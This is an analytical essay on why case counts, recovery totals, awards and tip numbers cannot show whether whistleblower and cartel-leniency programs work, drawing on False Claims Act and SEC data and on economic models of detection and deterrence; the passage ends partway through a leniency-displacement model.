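# Measuring whether whistleblower programs work when undetected misconduct cannot be observed

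## Why the number of cases cannot show whether a program works

A whistleblower program is a legal scheme that protects, and sometimes pays, people who report wrongdoing to an authority. A European Union directive protects whistleblowers, and the United States also pays them, sometimes millions of dollars, for information about tax evasion, securities fraud, ocean pollution and fraud in government purchasing. In *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) count dozens of countries that have introduced some kind of reward in recent decades.

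Agencies usually defend these programs by citing numbers of cases and sums of money. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, a press release from January 2026, reports 1,297 whistleblower suits for the year, up from 980 the year before. In it, the deputy attorney general says the record year "proves" that the law is still among the government's strongest weapons against fraud. That may be true, but the number of suits would also have risen if there had simply been more fraud.

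For some crimes, it would be easy to tell whether a program works, because victims call the police and their reports provide a crime rate to track. But customers who overpay because of price-fixing often don't know they have been cheated, as the economist Joseph Harrington pointed out in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. The same is true of much billing and accounting fraud. Wrongdoers also hide these offenses, so the authorities see only the ones that come to light.

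### Where most of the evidence comes from

The False Claims Act is a US law against cheating the government. Congress passed it in 1863, in response to Civil War profiteers, and strengthened it in 1986. Someone who discovers false bills, very often an employee of the firm that sends them, can hire a lawyer and sue the firm in federal civil court on the government's behalf, which is called a qui tam suit. The Justice Department may join the case or leave the whistleblower to continue alone. A losing defendant can owe up to three times the proven false claims. The whistleblower receives 15–25% of a settlement if the government joined and 25–30% if it did not (Leder-Luis 2023, *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*). A little over half of the suits concern health care.

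The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, runs a reward program that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Whistleblowers send information to the agency, which decides whether to act on it, rather than suing themselves. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*, the information must be original and lead to an enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions. The reward is 10–30% of the money collected.

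A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, and a leniency program spares or reduces penalties for the member that confesses first. Under the American program, described in the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* (2022), the first company or person to report its own part in a cartel and cooperate avoids prosecution. Since 2022 a company must also report promptly once it discovers the offence and take steps to prevent a repeat. The program dates from 1978, but firms rarely used it until it was redesigned in 1993, after which more than 50 jurisdictions adopted something similar. The informant took part in the offence and receives no payment, so the word "whistleblower" applies only loosely. Leniency programs are included here because economists have worked out the measurement problem for cartels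 in unusual detail.

### One observed number and two unknown ones

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, write the problem down as a line of elementary probability. Let F stand for a firm's committing fraud. Then

Pr(F) = Pr(F, caught) / Pr(caught | F)

The left-hand side is the prevalence of fraud, the share of firms committing it in a period, caught or not. The numerator on the right is the share of firms that commit fraud and get caught, and it is the only one of the three terms that anyone observes. The denominator is the detection likelihood, the chance that someone catches a fraud which has occurred. (Their estimate for normal times is about one in three, and they needed the collapse of a giant accounting firm to get it.) Rearrange the line, multiply by the number of firms, and it becomes

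**cases caught = misconduct committed × detection likelihood**

By definition, the number of detected cases equals the amount of misconduct multiplied by the share that is detected. Both of these are unknown, so the same number of cases could result from anything between a little misconduct with good detection and a great deal of misconduct with poor detection.

A whistleblower program may well change both unknowns. Its detection effect is the change in the share of misconduct that someone catches, and its deterrence effect is the change in how much misconduct people commit. The accounting scholars Berger and Lee, who study the SEC program, call deterrence the ultimate goal for regulators. They explain that even managers who have committed no fraud can't be sure what their employees know, so they might tighten internal controls to find any fraud before a whistleblower does. If the program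 works as its designers hope, the detection effect raises the number of cases and the deterrence effect lowers it.

In a hypothetical market, 100 frauds occur in a year and the authorities catch 30% of them. The comparison below covers this market and three ways it might change.

| | Frauds committed | Share caught | Cases | Frauds still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
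| Program A | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Program B | 100 | 45% | 45 | 55 |
| Fraud boom | 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 |

Program A prevents 40 frauds and cuts the number of hidden frauds by more than half, yet the number of cases does not change. Program B is a decent program but deters no fraud, and its cases rise by half. In the fraud boom, no program has any effect. Fraud grows, and cases rise by the same amount as under Program B, but nearly twice as many frauds stay hidden. Someone who saw only the case counts in the fourth column would rank Program A last and could not tell Program B from the fraud boom.

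Program A's number of cases stays the same because two changes cancel out. The 40 frauds that never happened would have produced 12 cases at the old 30% rate, and those cases are lost. The 60 frauds that did happen would have produced 18 cases at the old rate but produce 30 at the new one, which adds 12. These added cases are the program's incremental detection, meaning cases caught because of the program that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Program B has 15 such cases, and the boom has none.

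All of this depends on comparing what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the program (or, for a single case, without the report). The previous year is often a bad substitute. Suppose the number of frauds would have risen from 100 to 150 without a new program, but the program held it to 90 and raised the share caught to half. The authorities would again record 45 cases. The program would have prevented 60 frauds, but a comparison with the previous year would show a drop of only 10.

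A falling count is also ambiguous. Twenty cases could mean 40 frauds with half of them caught, or 100 frauds with a fifth of them caught because the agency is looking less. Harrington (2016), in *Successes and Challenges in the Fight against Cartels*, argues that if enforcement deters cartels, leniency applications and cases should start falling at some point, but knows of no country where they have. Harrington therefore treats the many applications and convictions as both an encouraging and a discouraging sign about cartel enforcement. The worry is reasonable, but a fall would not show that deterrence had worked, because budget cuts could also reduce the number of cases.

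### How a program could add cases and add misconduct

The fraud boom in the table is unrelated to any program, but a leniency program could cause something similar, at least in theory. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, build a model in which cartels form, collapse and sometimes get caught, and then add a leniency program to it.

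In the model, members of a working cartel have no reason to confess, because confessing would end their profits. When a cartel collapses, its members race to confess, because only one of them can escape the fine. The authority takes and wins all of these cases, but its staff is limited. A cartel in which nobody confesses is penalized only if someone discovers it, the authority investigates, and the authority wins, and the chance of winning such a case falls as the caseload grows. Confessions from collapsed cartels can therefore make working cartels less likely to be penalized.

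Under this arrangement, some unstable cartels never form, because their members expect a collapse and a race to apply for leniency. Stable cartels may last longer, because ordinary enforcement was the only threat to them and it is now weaker. If this effect is large enough, more industries have a cartel at any given time than before, even though the authority receives many leniency applications. This happens when penalties are low and a leniency case takes about as much staff time as any other. If ordinary enforcement stays as strong as it was, the leniency program generally reduces the number of cartels. Most laboratory experiments also find that leniency discourages cartels from forming.

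The model shows only that a leniency program could backfire, and it is not evidence that any actual program did. One of its premises looks realistic. According to figures that Harrington cites, of 110 European Commission cases between 1996 and 2012 in which a firm received leniency, only 13 had an application before the cartel ended.

Harrington and Chang assume that competition authorities are rewarded for results that can be observed, such as cases won and fines collected, and they quote an official telling Congress about a record number of jail days. They doubt that any incentive scheme would get officials to minimize the number of cartels, because nobody can observe that number.

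### What an evaluator wants to know

The quantity that matters is the change in total harm: the harm from all misconduct, caught and uncaught, compared with the counterfactual, and counting what the program itself costs. Leder-Luis sets out the terms for a single qui tam suit over health care billing. The suit is worth bringing, from society's point of view, if

β[π(1 − s)R + πDₛ + D_g] + H_b > C_w + C_d + C_p + H_c

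R is the money that a successful suit should recover, π is the chance that it succeeds, and s is the whistleblower's share, so the first term is what the government can expect to keep. Dₛ is specific deterrence, the later savings on the kind of conduct the case exposed. D_g is general deterrence, the savings on other kinds of misconduct by people who saw the case and were frightened by it. D_g is not multiplied by π because even a failed suit can frighten people. β is the value society puts on a dollar saved or recovered, which may be more than a dollar. H_b and H_c are benefits and harms to patients, since a lawsuit can change how doctors treat them. The remaining terms are the costs to the whistleblower, the defendant and the public.

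The whistleblower sues if the expected reward exceeds the private cost, that is, if πsR > C_w. This decision leaves out the other terms in the long formula, which are effects on other people.

Published totals mostly measure R, which grows with the damage already done. Deterrence concerns future damage, so its value can differ greatly from R. Leder-Luis gives the example of a small trickle of fraud that would otherwise continue forever. The recovery is small, perhaps too small for anyone to bother suing, yet stopping the fraud could be worth a lot. A scheme that had already run its course could bring a large recovery but leave nothing to stop. An evaluator who ranked cases by money recovered would wrongly place the finished scheme above the ongoing one.

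The formula covers one lawsuit, with the law already in place, and Leder-Luis explicitly does not estimate what would happen without the law. Judging a whole program requires more. Nyreröd and Spagnolo ask for the personal costs and benefits to whistleblowers, the costs to firms, and the deterrence effects. They note that some violations would have been discovered anyway, and say that few rigorous analyses of this sort exist. Berger and Lee do not study the program's possible costs.

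False reports are one of those costs, and they also make the identity unreliable, because it assumes that every case is real. Many cases never reach a verdict. The frauds that Dyck and colleagues count are all alleged ones that ended in settlements. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models the effect of rewards when courts make mistakes. If courts demand too much proof, employees never report and the firm always cheats. If courts demand too little, employees report whether or not the firm is guilty, so the firm gains little by staying honest and again always cheats. The number of cases therefore differs greatly between the two situations, although the amount of misconduct is the same. According to the paper, false reports have not been a major problem for several of the American programs, and careful design, including penalties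 for lying, can limit them.

"Studying detected fraud does not tell us how much undetected fraud is occurring," write Berger and Lee, as quoted in Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* There is also no easy comparison group, because the SEC program reached all public US companies at almost the same time. Researchers have had to estimate undetected fraud indirectly.

The starting point is recoveries, awards and tip counts, which mainly measure how active agencies and informants are. For individual cases, researchers can ask whether investigators would have found the misconduct without the whistleblower. Court files and press reports show which complaints become public, and so how much those complaints may differ from the rest. Occasionally a scandal brings sudden scrutiny to one group of firms and exposes old frauds that ordinary enforcement had missed. Statistical models can be used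 to infer hidden cases from detected ones, but they require strong assumptions. Random audits, planted tests and confidential surveys can look for misconduct without waiting for anyone to report it. When a law applies to some firms earlier than others, economists can use the difference in timing to separate deterrence from detection. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have long collected reports of precursors, which are events that did no harm but raised the chance of serious harm by an amount that engineers can estimate. New laws and company channels for AI whistleblowers will also produce records, about dangers that often have not yet caused any harm and that leave no money to recover.

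## What recovery totals, awards and tip counts measure

The SEC and the Justice Department publish annual figures on their reward programs for fiscal years ending September 30. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 whistleblower tips and more than $60 million in awards to 48 people. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists more than $255 million in awards to 47 people. *The SEC's Whistleblower Program Is Key to Protecting the Economy* (Schiffrin, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Better Markets, gives the number of tips in fiscal 2024 as 24,980. The newest official numbers for the False Claims Act are in the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*, a table covering fiscal 1987 through 2025.

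| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tips to the SEC | 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| SEC awards | $255 million | $60 million |
| New qui tam suits | 980 | 1,297 |
| False Claims Act settlements and judgments | $3.13 billion | $6.89 billion |
| Part of these from qui tam suits | $2.63 billion | $5.34 billion |
| Whistleblowers' shares | $479 million | $330 million |

The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

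Annual totals for recoveries, awards and tips can double or halve for reasons that have little to do with how much fraud there is or how well anyone detects it. They are therefore not safe evidence that the SEC program did very badly in 2025 and better in 2026, or that the False Claims Act had the best year in its history.

### A few huge cases dominate

Leder-Luis obtained records of 5,967 completed qui tam suits through a freedom-of-information request, 3,269 of them about health care. Only 35.7% of the health care suits recovered any money. Among those that did, the median settlement was $1.5 million and the mean was $22.7 million, with a standard deviation of $87 million. A few very large settlements make the mean fifteen times the median.

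With a spread like this, luck alone can move a yearly total a long way. Take a year with 75 settlements, each drawn at random from that distribution. The expected total is 75 × $22.7 million, or about $1.7 billion, and the standard deviation of the total is √75 × $87 million, or about $750 million. So the total could easily rise or fall by 40% with no change in fraud, in the law or in anyone's effort. (This is rough, and probably overstates the swings within a single year, because settlements grew over the decades that the data cover.)

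The figure of 75 is realistic, because in the same data the number of health care suits that ended in a settlement has stayed at around 75 a year since 1995. Settlement money rose from $80.6 million in 1995 to more than $4 billion in 2012, and much of the 2012 total came from one $1.5 billion settlement with the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Someone who judged the law by settlement money would conclude that it had become about fifty times as powerful, even though the number of successful suits had stayed almost the same.

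A few large cases and awards also account for much of the recent totals. Six cases supplied nearly 60% of the record recoveries in fiscal 2025, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). At the SEC, the single award reported in Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) was about a third of everything the agency awarded in fiscal 2026. Three people received nearly 90% of the $88 million in awards that the SEC had disclosed for the year by August, according to Whistleblower Network News, a specialist news site.

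### Sums ordered and sums collected

The Justice Department's table is headed "settlements and judgments", although its officials call the total "recoveries". A judgment is a court's order to pay, but the losing firm may never pay if it wins an appeal or goes bankrupt. Three of the six largest cases of 2025 were judgments on appeal, together worth more than $2.8 billion. Without them, the year's total would be about $4.1 billion, still high but well below the $6.2 billion of 2014.

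The largest of these judgments, against the drug company Janssen, also shows how much a total can differ from the harm done. According to the law firm JGL, a jury found $120 million in damages. The court tripled that to $360 million and added a penalty of $8,000 for each of 159,574 false claims, or almost $1.3 billion more. The judgment totals about $1.6 billion, more than 13 times the damages the jury found. Janssen has appealed, arguing that the sum is excessive and that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. Law360 (2026) reported that in another of the year's big cases, the pharmacy company Omnicare appealed a $949 million judgment and then filed for bankruptcy, which paused the appeal.

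The whistleblowers' shares are a rough check on how much money has arrived, because the government calculates them from what it has collected. In suits the government declined to join, the shares came to 28% of the reported settlements and judgments in fiscal 2024, which is within the legal range. In fiscal 2025 they came to 2%, or $44 million out of $2.29 billion. Some shares may be late for other reasons, but most of that $2.29 billion had evidently not been paid.

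SEC figures have the same gap in several places. In one fiscal 2025 case, the agency granted an award but paid nothing because it had collected nothing from the defendant. That year it awarded about $60 million but paid $170 million, because it was paying awards it already owed. A report could give either number as "SEC whistleblower awards in 2025". Payments to defrauded investors follow another schedule. EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026) puts them at $731 million for fiscal 2026, while Orrick (2026) gives about $262 million for the year before. These payments nearly tripled in a year when the SEC brought 22% fewer enforcement actions.

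Even the money that arrives is a transfer from the defendant to the government and the whistleblower. Taxpayers gain what the firm's owners lose, and everyone involved also spends time and legal fees. Because the money is a transfer, Leder-Luis leaves the whistleblower's share out of the calculation of social welfare. A recovery benefits society if a dollar is worth more in public hands than in the defendant's, for example because the government can then tax less. This difference in value is one reason the formula for a single suit includes β. A recovery also benefits society if it deters other people from committing fraud. The sum recovered does not show how large either benefit is.

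### Old misconduct, current staff

The typical health care suit in Leder-Luis's data took 964 days from filing to closure, and the fraud occurred before the filing. SEC whistleblowers can claim an award only after the enforcement action is over, and the agency often takes four years or more to act on valid claims, according to a complaint that Schiffrin quotes. A total for 2025 therefore largely reflects what people did and reported years earlier.

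The fiscal 2025 record also depends partly on when cases happened to settle. Two of the year's six largest False Claims Act cases settled within about two weeks after fiscal 2024 ended, and slightly earlier settlements would have moved their recoveries into that year's total. Covington calculates that more than $1.3 billion of the record came from cases settled under the previous administration, and another $1.3 billion from cases filed under it. Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review* warns that the data alone may be of limited use for judging how aggressive the new administration will be.

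These measures also vary with an agency's effort and priorities. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026), by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, links that year's slowdown to a 17% cut in SEC staff and to new priorities. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC denied all 24 award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Yet the SEC finished the year with more than double the previous year's awards. Changes in the amount of fraud surely don't explain that swing.

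The SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency's leaders say they don't measure success by case counts or dollar amounts. They are right, although the Justice Department treated its own numbers as a measure of success in a record year.

New qui tam suits are a more current measure than settlements because the Justice Department counts them when they arrive, but they still reflect what lawyers think the government wants. Of the 317 additional suits in fiscal 2025, 221 concerned neither health care nor defense. During that year the department set up a trade fraud task force and made tariff evasion a priority. Some whistleblowers and their lawyers may have filed suits in response, though the totals alone can't confirm it. Cases that the government starts itself are also harder to compare over longer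 periods, because before October 2019 the department's table left out settlements that local US Attorneys' offices handled separately.

### Two people and 26,000 tips

The SEC discloses in its fiscal 2025 report that two people sent about 12,000 of that year's 27,000 tips and more than 14,000 the year before. Their tips made up more than half of the 24,980 received in fiscal 2024, a total that Schiffrin presents as a record, up from 18,354.

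Leaving them out changes the trend as well as the level. The total rose by about 8% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, while tips from everyone else rose by about a third or more, from fewer than 11,000 to roughly 15,000. That larger increase is good news for the program, or possibly bad news about fraud. The growth rate differs again for the SEC's broader count of tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds, which Orrick reports rose nearly 19% to 53,753 in fiscal 2025.

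Even without such oddities, a tip count would be hard to interpret. Tips can increase because there is more fraud, because more people have heard of the rewards, or because law firms advertise. The ratio of 48 awards to 27,000 tips, about one in 560, is also a poor measure of how many tips are useful, because most of those awards were for tips from earlier years and nearly half of the 27,000 tips came from two people.

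### Why a faster program recovers less

Better reporting would fix some of these problems. An agency could publish medians, report only money it has collected, and give less weight to tips from the people who submit the most. A more basic problem would remain, because a program that catches fraud sooner has less to recover.

Suppose a fraud costs the government $10 million a year and would run for ten years if nobody stopped it. A slow program catches it after six years and a fast program after one. In the comparison below, "single damages" means repaying exactly what the government lost.

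| | Caught after six years | Caught after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to the fraud | $60 million | $10 million |
| Losses prevented | $40 million | $90 million |
| Recovery, single damages | $60 million | $10 million |
| Recovery, triple damages | $180 million | $30 million |

The fast program prevents $50 million more in losses than the slow one but recovers $50 million less. With triple damages, and before the whistleblower's share is deducted, the slow program brings the treasury $120 million more than the fraud took and the fast one only $20 million more, so letting the fraud continue appears profitable.

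A whistleblower who is paid a percentage has a similar incentive to delay reporting. If misconduct causes $10 million in damages a year, a 20% share of single damages is worth $2 million after one year and $12 million after six. The SEC tries to counter this by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal 2025.

The arithmetic is a simple case of Leder-Luis's formula for damages. Leaving out the adjustment for the value of money over time, it is

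Damages = ∫ (S_f − S_n) dt, from the start of the fraud to the date of the lawsuit

S_f is what the government spends with the fraud going on, and S_n is what it would spend without it. In the example, the difference is a constant $10 million a year, so damages are $10 million times the number of years the fraud ran before the lawsuit, and the recovery is proportional to damages. If the lawsuit ends the fraud, the losses prevented are the same yearly difference added up over the years after the lawsuit. For any given fraud, an earlier lawsuit therefore reduces damages and increases prevented losses by the same amount.

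Annual recoveries would be even more confusing during a change from a slow program to a fast one. Suppose one such fraud begins every year. The slow program catches one six-year-old fraud each year and recovers $60 million in single damages. When the program speeds up, it catches the six-year-old fraud and the five younger ones still running in its first fast year, and recovers 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 60 = $210 million. From then on it catches one one-year-old fraud each year and recovers $10 million.

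Annual recoveries therefore rise from $60 million to a record $210 million, then fall 95% to $10 million. The head of the agency would have to explain that drop, even though the government's yearly losses would have fallen from $60 million, with six frauds running at any time, to $10 million, with one.

In real programs, a drop in recoveries doesn't prove that detection has become faster. An agency could report speed directly, though only for frauds that were caught, by publishing how long each had run before the whistleblower came forward. Leder-Luis found filing dates and descriptions of the conduct in court papers and settlement agreements for the suits he studied closely, so the information needed often exists.

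### The case for the headline figures

Schiffrin calls the SEC program a resounding success "by any measure". The main evidence is more than $6 billion in sanctions from enforcement actions that whistleblowers helped to bring. Schiffrin adds that the awards cost taxpayers nothing, because the SEC pays them out of money from violators. Schiffrin also argues that the agency can't watch the markets alone, since it is responsible for 33,000 regulated entities, 8,300 companies that file public reports and 56,000 private funds, and that it will need outside information even more if its staff shrinks.

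The $6 billion in sanctions doesn't measure what the tips achieved, since some of those actions might have succeeded without them. The argument about staff is still a persuasive reason to want tips. SEC commissioners Mark Uyeda and Hester Peirce have also worried that the agency has an incentive to make awards as large as possible, because it can use them as a metric of success. Schiffrin agrees with them that award orders should disclose more, mainly so that the public can appreciate what whistleblowers contribute.

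In *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, the TAF Coalition, which promotes the False Claims Act, points to $2.29 billion from suits that the government had declined to join. This figure is stronger evidence because the government chose not to run these cases, so the money more plausibly depended on the whistleblower. But the Janssen judgment makes up about 70% of the $2.29 billion, and the group acknowledges in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that the government has not yet recovered any of the judgment.

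The longer record is more reliable. Since fiscal 1987, whistleblowers have received almost $1.4 billion as their share of recoveries in suits the government declined to join. At the legal rate of 25–30%, this implies that about $5 billion was actually collected. The law also appears to pay for itself in the narrow budgetary sense. Leder-Luis estimates that federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower suits in 2018, when those suits brought in about $2.1 billion.

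Advocates also argue in Whistleblower Network News that if the SEC keeps denying award claims, fewer people will come forward and more fraud will go undetected. The prediction is sensible, and most economists would expect rewards to matter, but the yearly totals don't confirm or refute it. Although SEC awards fell by three-quarters in fiscal 2025 while tips rose, people thinking of reporting may not hear about a change in awards for a year or two, and may care more about the largest award than the total.

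The figures establish that people send in tips and that some of the tips lead to sanctions. The SEC turns down people whose information its staff never used, and it issued final denials to 275 people in fiscal 2025. The 48 awards that year therefore mean that whistleblowers helped with 31 cases, though the help varied a great deal. One whistleblower's tip about a possible ongoing fraud led the SEC to open an investigation. Another whistleblower helped with an investigation already under way by explaining complicated transactions, which saved the staff a lot of time.

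## Whether a case would have been found without the whistleblower

Both whistleblowers helped the SEC, but only one may have revealed a fraud it would otherwise have missed. A tip can produce a new case, an accelerated one or a strengthened one. In a new case, the authorities would never have caught the misconduct without the tip. In an accelerated case, they would have caught it later. In a strengthened case, they would have caught it at about the same time, but with weaker evidence and perhaps a smaller penalty.

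Only new cases count as incremental detection, and they can be worth far more than cases that would have been found anyway. In the earlier example, a fraud would run for ten years and cost the government $10 million a year. A tip that stops it after one year prevents $90 million in losses if nobody else would ever have noticed, but $20 million if auditors would have found it at the end of the third year. If investigators were about to stop the fraud anyway, the tip prevents no losses, though it may add to the penalty. The agency would count one successful case in all three situations.

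### What an award proves

The SEC posts a notice after every enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions, and people who sent tips can then apply for an award. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021), their information must have "caused the opening of or significantly advanced" the investigation. Someone who helps with an existing investigation can therefore earn as large a share as someone who starts a new one. This is a sensible way to reward useful information, but an award doesn't prove that the SEC would have missed the case without the tip.

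For several years the SEC published how many award recipients had prompted a new investigation and how many had helped with an existing one. Platt (2023) collects the figures in *Going Dark(er)*. About half of all recipients up to 2015 had prompted a new investigation, as had 71% of those up to 2020. In 2021 alone, the share was 56%. Weighting the last two figures by the number of recipients (106 up to 2020 and 108 in 2021) gives about 63% for the program's first decade. The SEC left the split out of its 2022 report without explanation. Platt suggests possible reasons, including a shortage of staff and embarrassment at how few awards went to people who had exposed new frauds, but says it is impossible to tell.

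Incremental detection could be higher than 63%, even though some of those investigations would have started later without the tip, because a tip can also save an open investigation that would otherwise fail. If the staff were getting nowhere until an insider explained the documents, the case depended on the tip, but the SEC would have classed it as help with an existing investigation. The percentage also leaves out tips that helped with smaller cases. In 2021 the SEC was tracking more than 1,300 matters in which a tip had opened an inquiry or gone to staff working on one, and many such matters never lead to $1 million in sanctions.

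### Comparing enforcement actions with and without whistleblowers

The most detailed evidence on strengthened cases comes from *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018). It covers 658 actions that the SEC and the Justice Department brought over misleading financial statements after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on corporate accounting. Of these actions, 148 involved a whistleblower.

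Most of the whistleblowers came from the files of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA mainly handles workplace safety, but it also takes complaints from employees who say their company punished them for reporting financial misconduct, and it must pass the allegations to the SEC. Call and colleagues obtained 934 such allegations, made between 2002 and 2010, through a freedom-of-information request. They might have found no effect, because regulators can demand documents and question employees even when no whistleblower has come forward.

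*Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (ASU News, 2017) reports that a whistleblower's involvement was associated with an 8.5% higher likelihood of monetary sanctions on the company and a 6.6% higher likelihood of criminal sanctions on employees. With a whistleblower involved, the predicted penalty for a company rose from $8.7 million to $30.5 million, and the penalties for its employees rose from $22.8 million to $69.4 million. Prison sentences rose from 22.5 months to 41.9 months.

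The researchers urge caution about these amounts because a few very large penalties dominate the data. Their drafts show how much the amounts can change. Posner (2014) summarizes the first draft, and *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) describes a later one. Both drafts used a longer period.

| Increase associated with a whistleblower | 2014 draft | 2015 draft | Published version |
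|---|---|---|---|
| Actions studied | 1,133 (1978–2012) | 1,133 (1978–2012) | 658 (after the 2002 act) |
| Actions with a whistleblower | 145 | 145 | 148 |
| Company penalties | $90–93 million | $77 million | $22 million |
| Employee penalties | $50–57 million | $39 million | $47 million |
| Prison sentences | 22–27 months | 22 months | 19 months |

The published dollar figures apply to cases that ended in a monetary penalty, so the columns are not exactly comparable. The prison result changed fairly little between versions, but the estimate for companies fell by three-quarters. According to the 2015 draft, regulators would not have obtained $16.86 billion in penalties without whistleblowers. The published paper reports an association, which is about as much as the data can support.

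The most important result for this question is that only 13 of the 148 whistleblower cases in Call and colleagues' study had a "tipster", meaning a whistleblower who complained before the first known government inquiry. In the other 135 (91%), the whistleblower came forward after an inquiry had begun. The study is therefore almost entirely about strengthened cases. Even if all 13 tipsters exposed frauds that nobody else would have found, those would be only 2% of the 658 actions.

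The SEC's figures, in which well over half of award recipients started an investigation, seem to contradict this, but they cover only people whose tips demonstrably helped, nearly all of them under a reward program that barely existed when the OSHA complaints came in. Call and colleagues had to use the date of the OSHA complaint, and an employee who complains of retaliation may well have gone to the SEC months earlier. They also could not tell whether the SEC or the Justice Department used what a whistleblower had reported. The true share of tipsters was probably higher than 9%, though it is hard to say by how much.

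### Do whistleblowers just pick bigger cases?

An employee is more likely to risk a career over a huge fraud than a small one. Lawyers, who receive a share of the award, also have a reason to prefer large cases with good evidence. Those cases would bring heavier penalties even without a whistleblower.

Call and colleagues acknowledge the problem and answer it in two ways. First, they control for the seriousness of the case, using the factors that the SEC and the Justice Department say they consider when setting penalties. The controls in the 2015 draft include the fall in the company's share price when the news came out, the length of the violation, the number and type of violations, the number of top executives named, and whether the company bribed foreigners, misled its auditor or cooperated. They also include the company's size, growth and debt. The differences in penalties remain with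 these controls.

The draft also addresses this problem by reweighting cases. The researchers use each case's visible features to estimate the probability p that it would have a whistleblower. Cases with a whistleblower get a weight of 1/p, and cases without one get 1/(1 − p). A small, unremarkable case with a whistleblower then counts heavily, because it is the best available comparison for the many similar cases without one. The researchers then predict penalties separately from each weighted group and take the average difference. By this method, whistleblowers accounted for 27.5% of all penalties, compared with 21% in the simpler analysis. The estimate should have fallen if whistleblowers were merely picking cases that looked bigger.

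Neither answer accounts for factors the researchers could not observe. For example, an employee who has found an incriminating email is more likely to come forward, and the email would support a large penalty no matter who found it. Long cases may also lead to more whistleblowers, because the 2015 draft counts any complaint made before the regulatory proceedings ended, and a long investigation gives employees more time to complain. This could partly explain the draft's finding that cases with whistleblowers lasted about ten months longer. In the published version, regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. The trade publication CFO reports that discovery tended to come faster in cases with tipsters, while proceedings tended to last longer when the whistleblower arrived after the inquiry had begun.

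Some of the controls could also hide part of a real effect. If a whistleblower shows investigators that the fraud began two years earlier than they thought, or that the finance chief knew, the case will look more serious because of the whistleblower. Controlling for seriousness then excludes the resulting extra penalty from the whistleblower's estimated effect. Insiders quite plausibly help regulators win heavier penalties, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate could be too high or too low.

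All of these comparisons start with cases that ended in enforcement, but the first draft also looked at complaints that did not. Posner reports that the odds of an enforcement action were 5.76 times higher for firms with an earlier complaint, but that about 85% of complaints led to no action. A real fraud makes both a complaint and an investigation more likely, so the higher odds do not show that complaints cause cases. The researchers took the 85% to mean that many complaints were frivolous or too vague to use. Some were surely good complaints that the government missed, and the draft cannot distinguish these from the frivolous or vague ones.

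### What tips may displace

A program can also change how misconduct is handled when it would have come to light anyway. When Congress created the SEC program, companies worried that rewards would lead employees to report to the SEC instead of to internal compliance departments. If a compliance officer would have stopped a fraud within a month, an SEC case adds a penalty but doesn't increase the amount of fraud detected.

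In the annual reports that Platt collects, between 75% and 85% of the insiders who received awards had first raised the matter inside the company or, in most years' wording, knew that a supervisor or compliance officer was already aware of it. This is mildly reassuring, because it means that in most of these cases the company had a chance to deal with the matter itself. But the figures cover only insiders who won awards, and nobody knows what the share would have been without rewards. The SEC also stopped reporting this figure in 2022.

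Tips may also change which offenses an agency pursues. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, compiled about 3,149 SEC actions from 2011 to 2025 with sanctions above $1 million. Cases involving bad record-keeping accounted for roughly 60% of the $55.8 billion in sanctions, and insider trading for about 1.2%. They argue that employees can document offenses that leave records inside one firm, but can rarely see market manipulation, which is visible only in trading across many firms. The SEC may then build expertise in what employees report and neglect other offenses.

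This is a reasonable worry, but it can hardly be tested with these data. The SEC does not disclose which cases involved a whistleblower, and the dataset has no years before the program for comparison. It also includes $5.8 billion in sanctions from a campaign against bankers who did business on private messaging apps, and those cases typically came from routine examinations rather than tips. Jochnowitz and colleagues accept that they cannot confirm the mechanism, and that record-keeping offenses may just be more common.

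### How confessions can crowd out other cases

The leniency model of Harrington and Chang, in which confessions from collapsed cartels weaken enforcement against working ones, gives an exact condition for this kind of displacement. The chance that a cartel is penalized without a confession is

σ = q × r × s

where q is the chance that the authority discovers the cartel, r is the share of discovered cartels it investigates, and s is the chance that it wins. The chance of winning depends on the workload:

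s = p(wL + R)

L is the number of leniency cases, and R is the number of ordinary cases. w is the staff time a leniency case takes, as a fraction of the time an ordinary case takes, and p is a function that falls as the workload rises.

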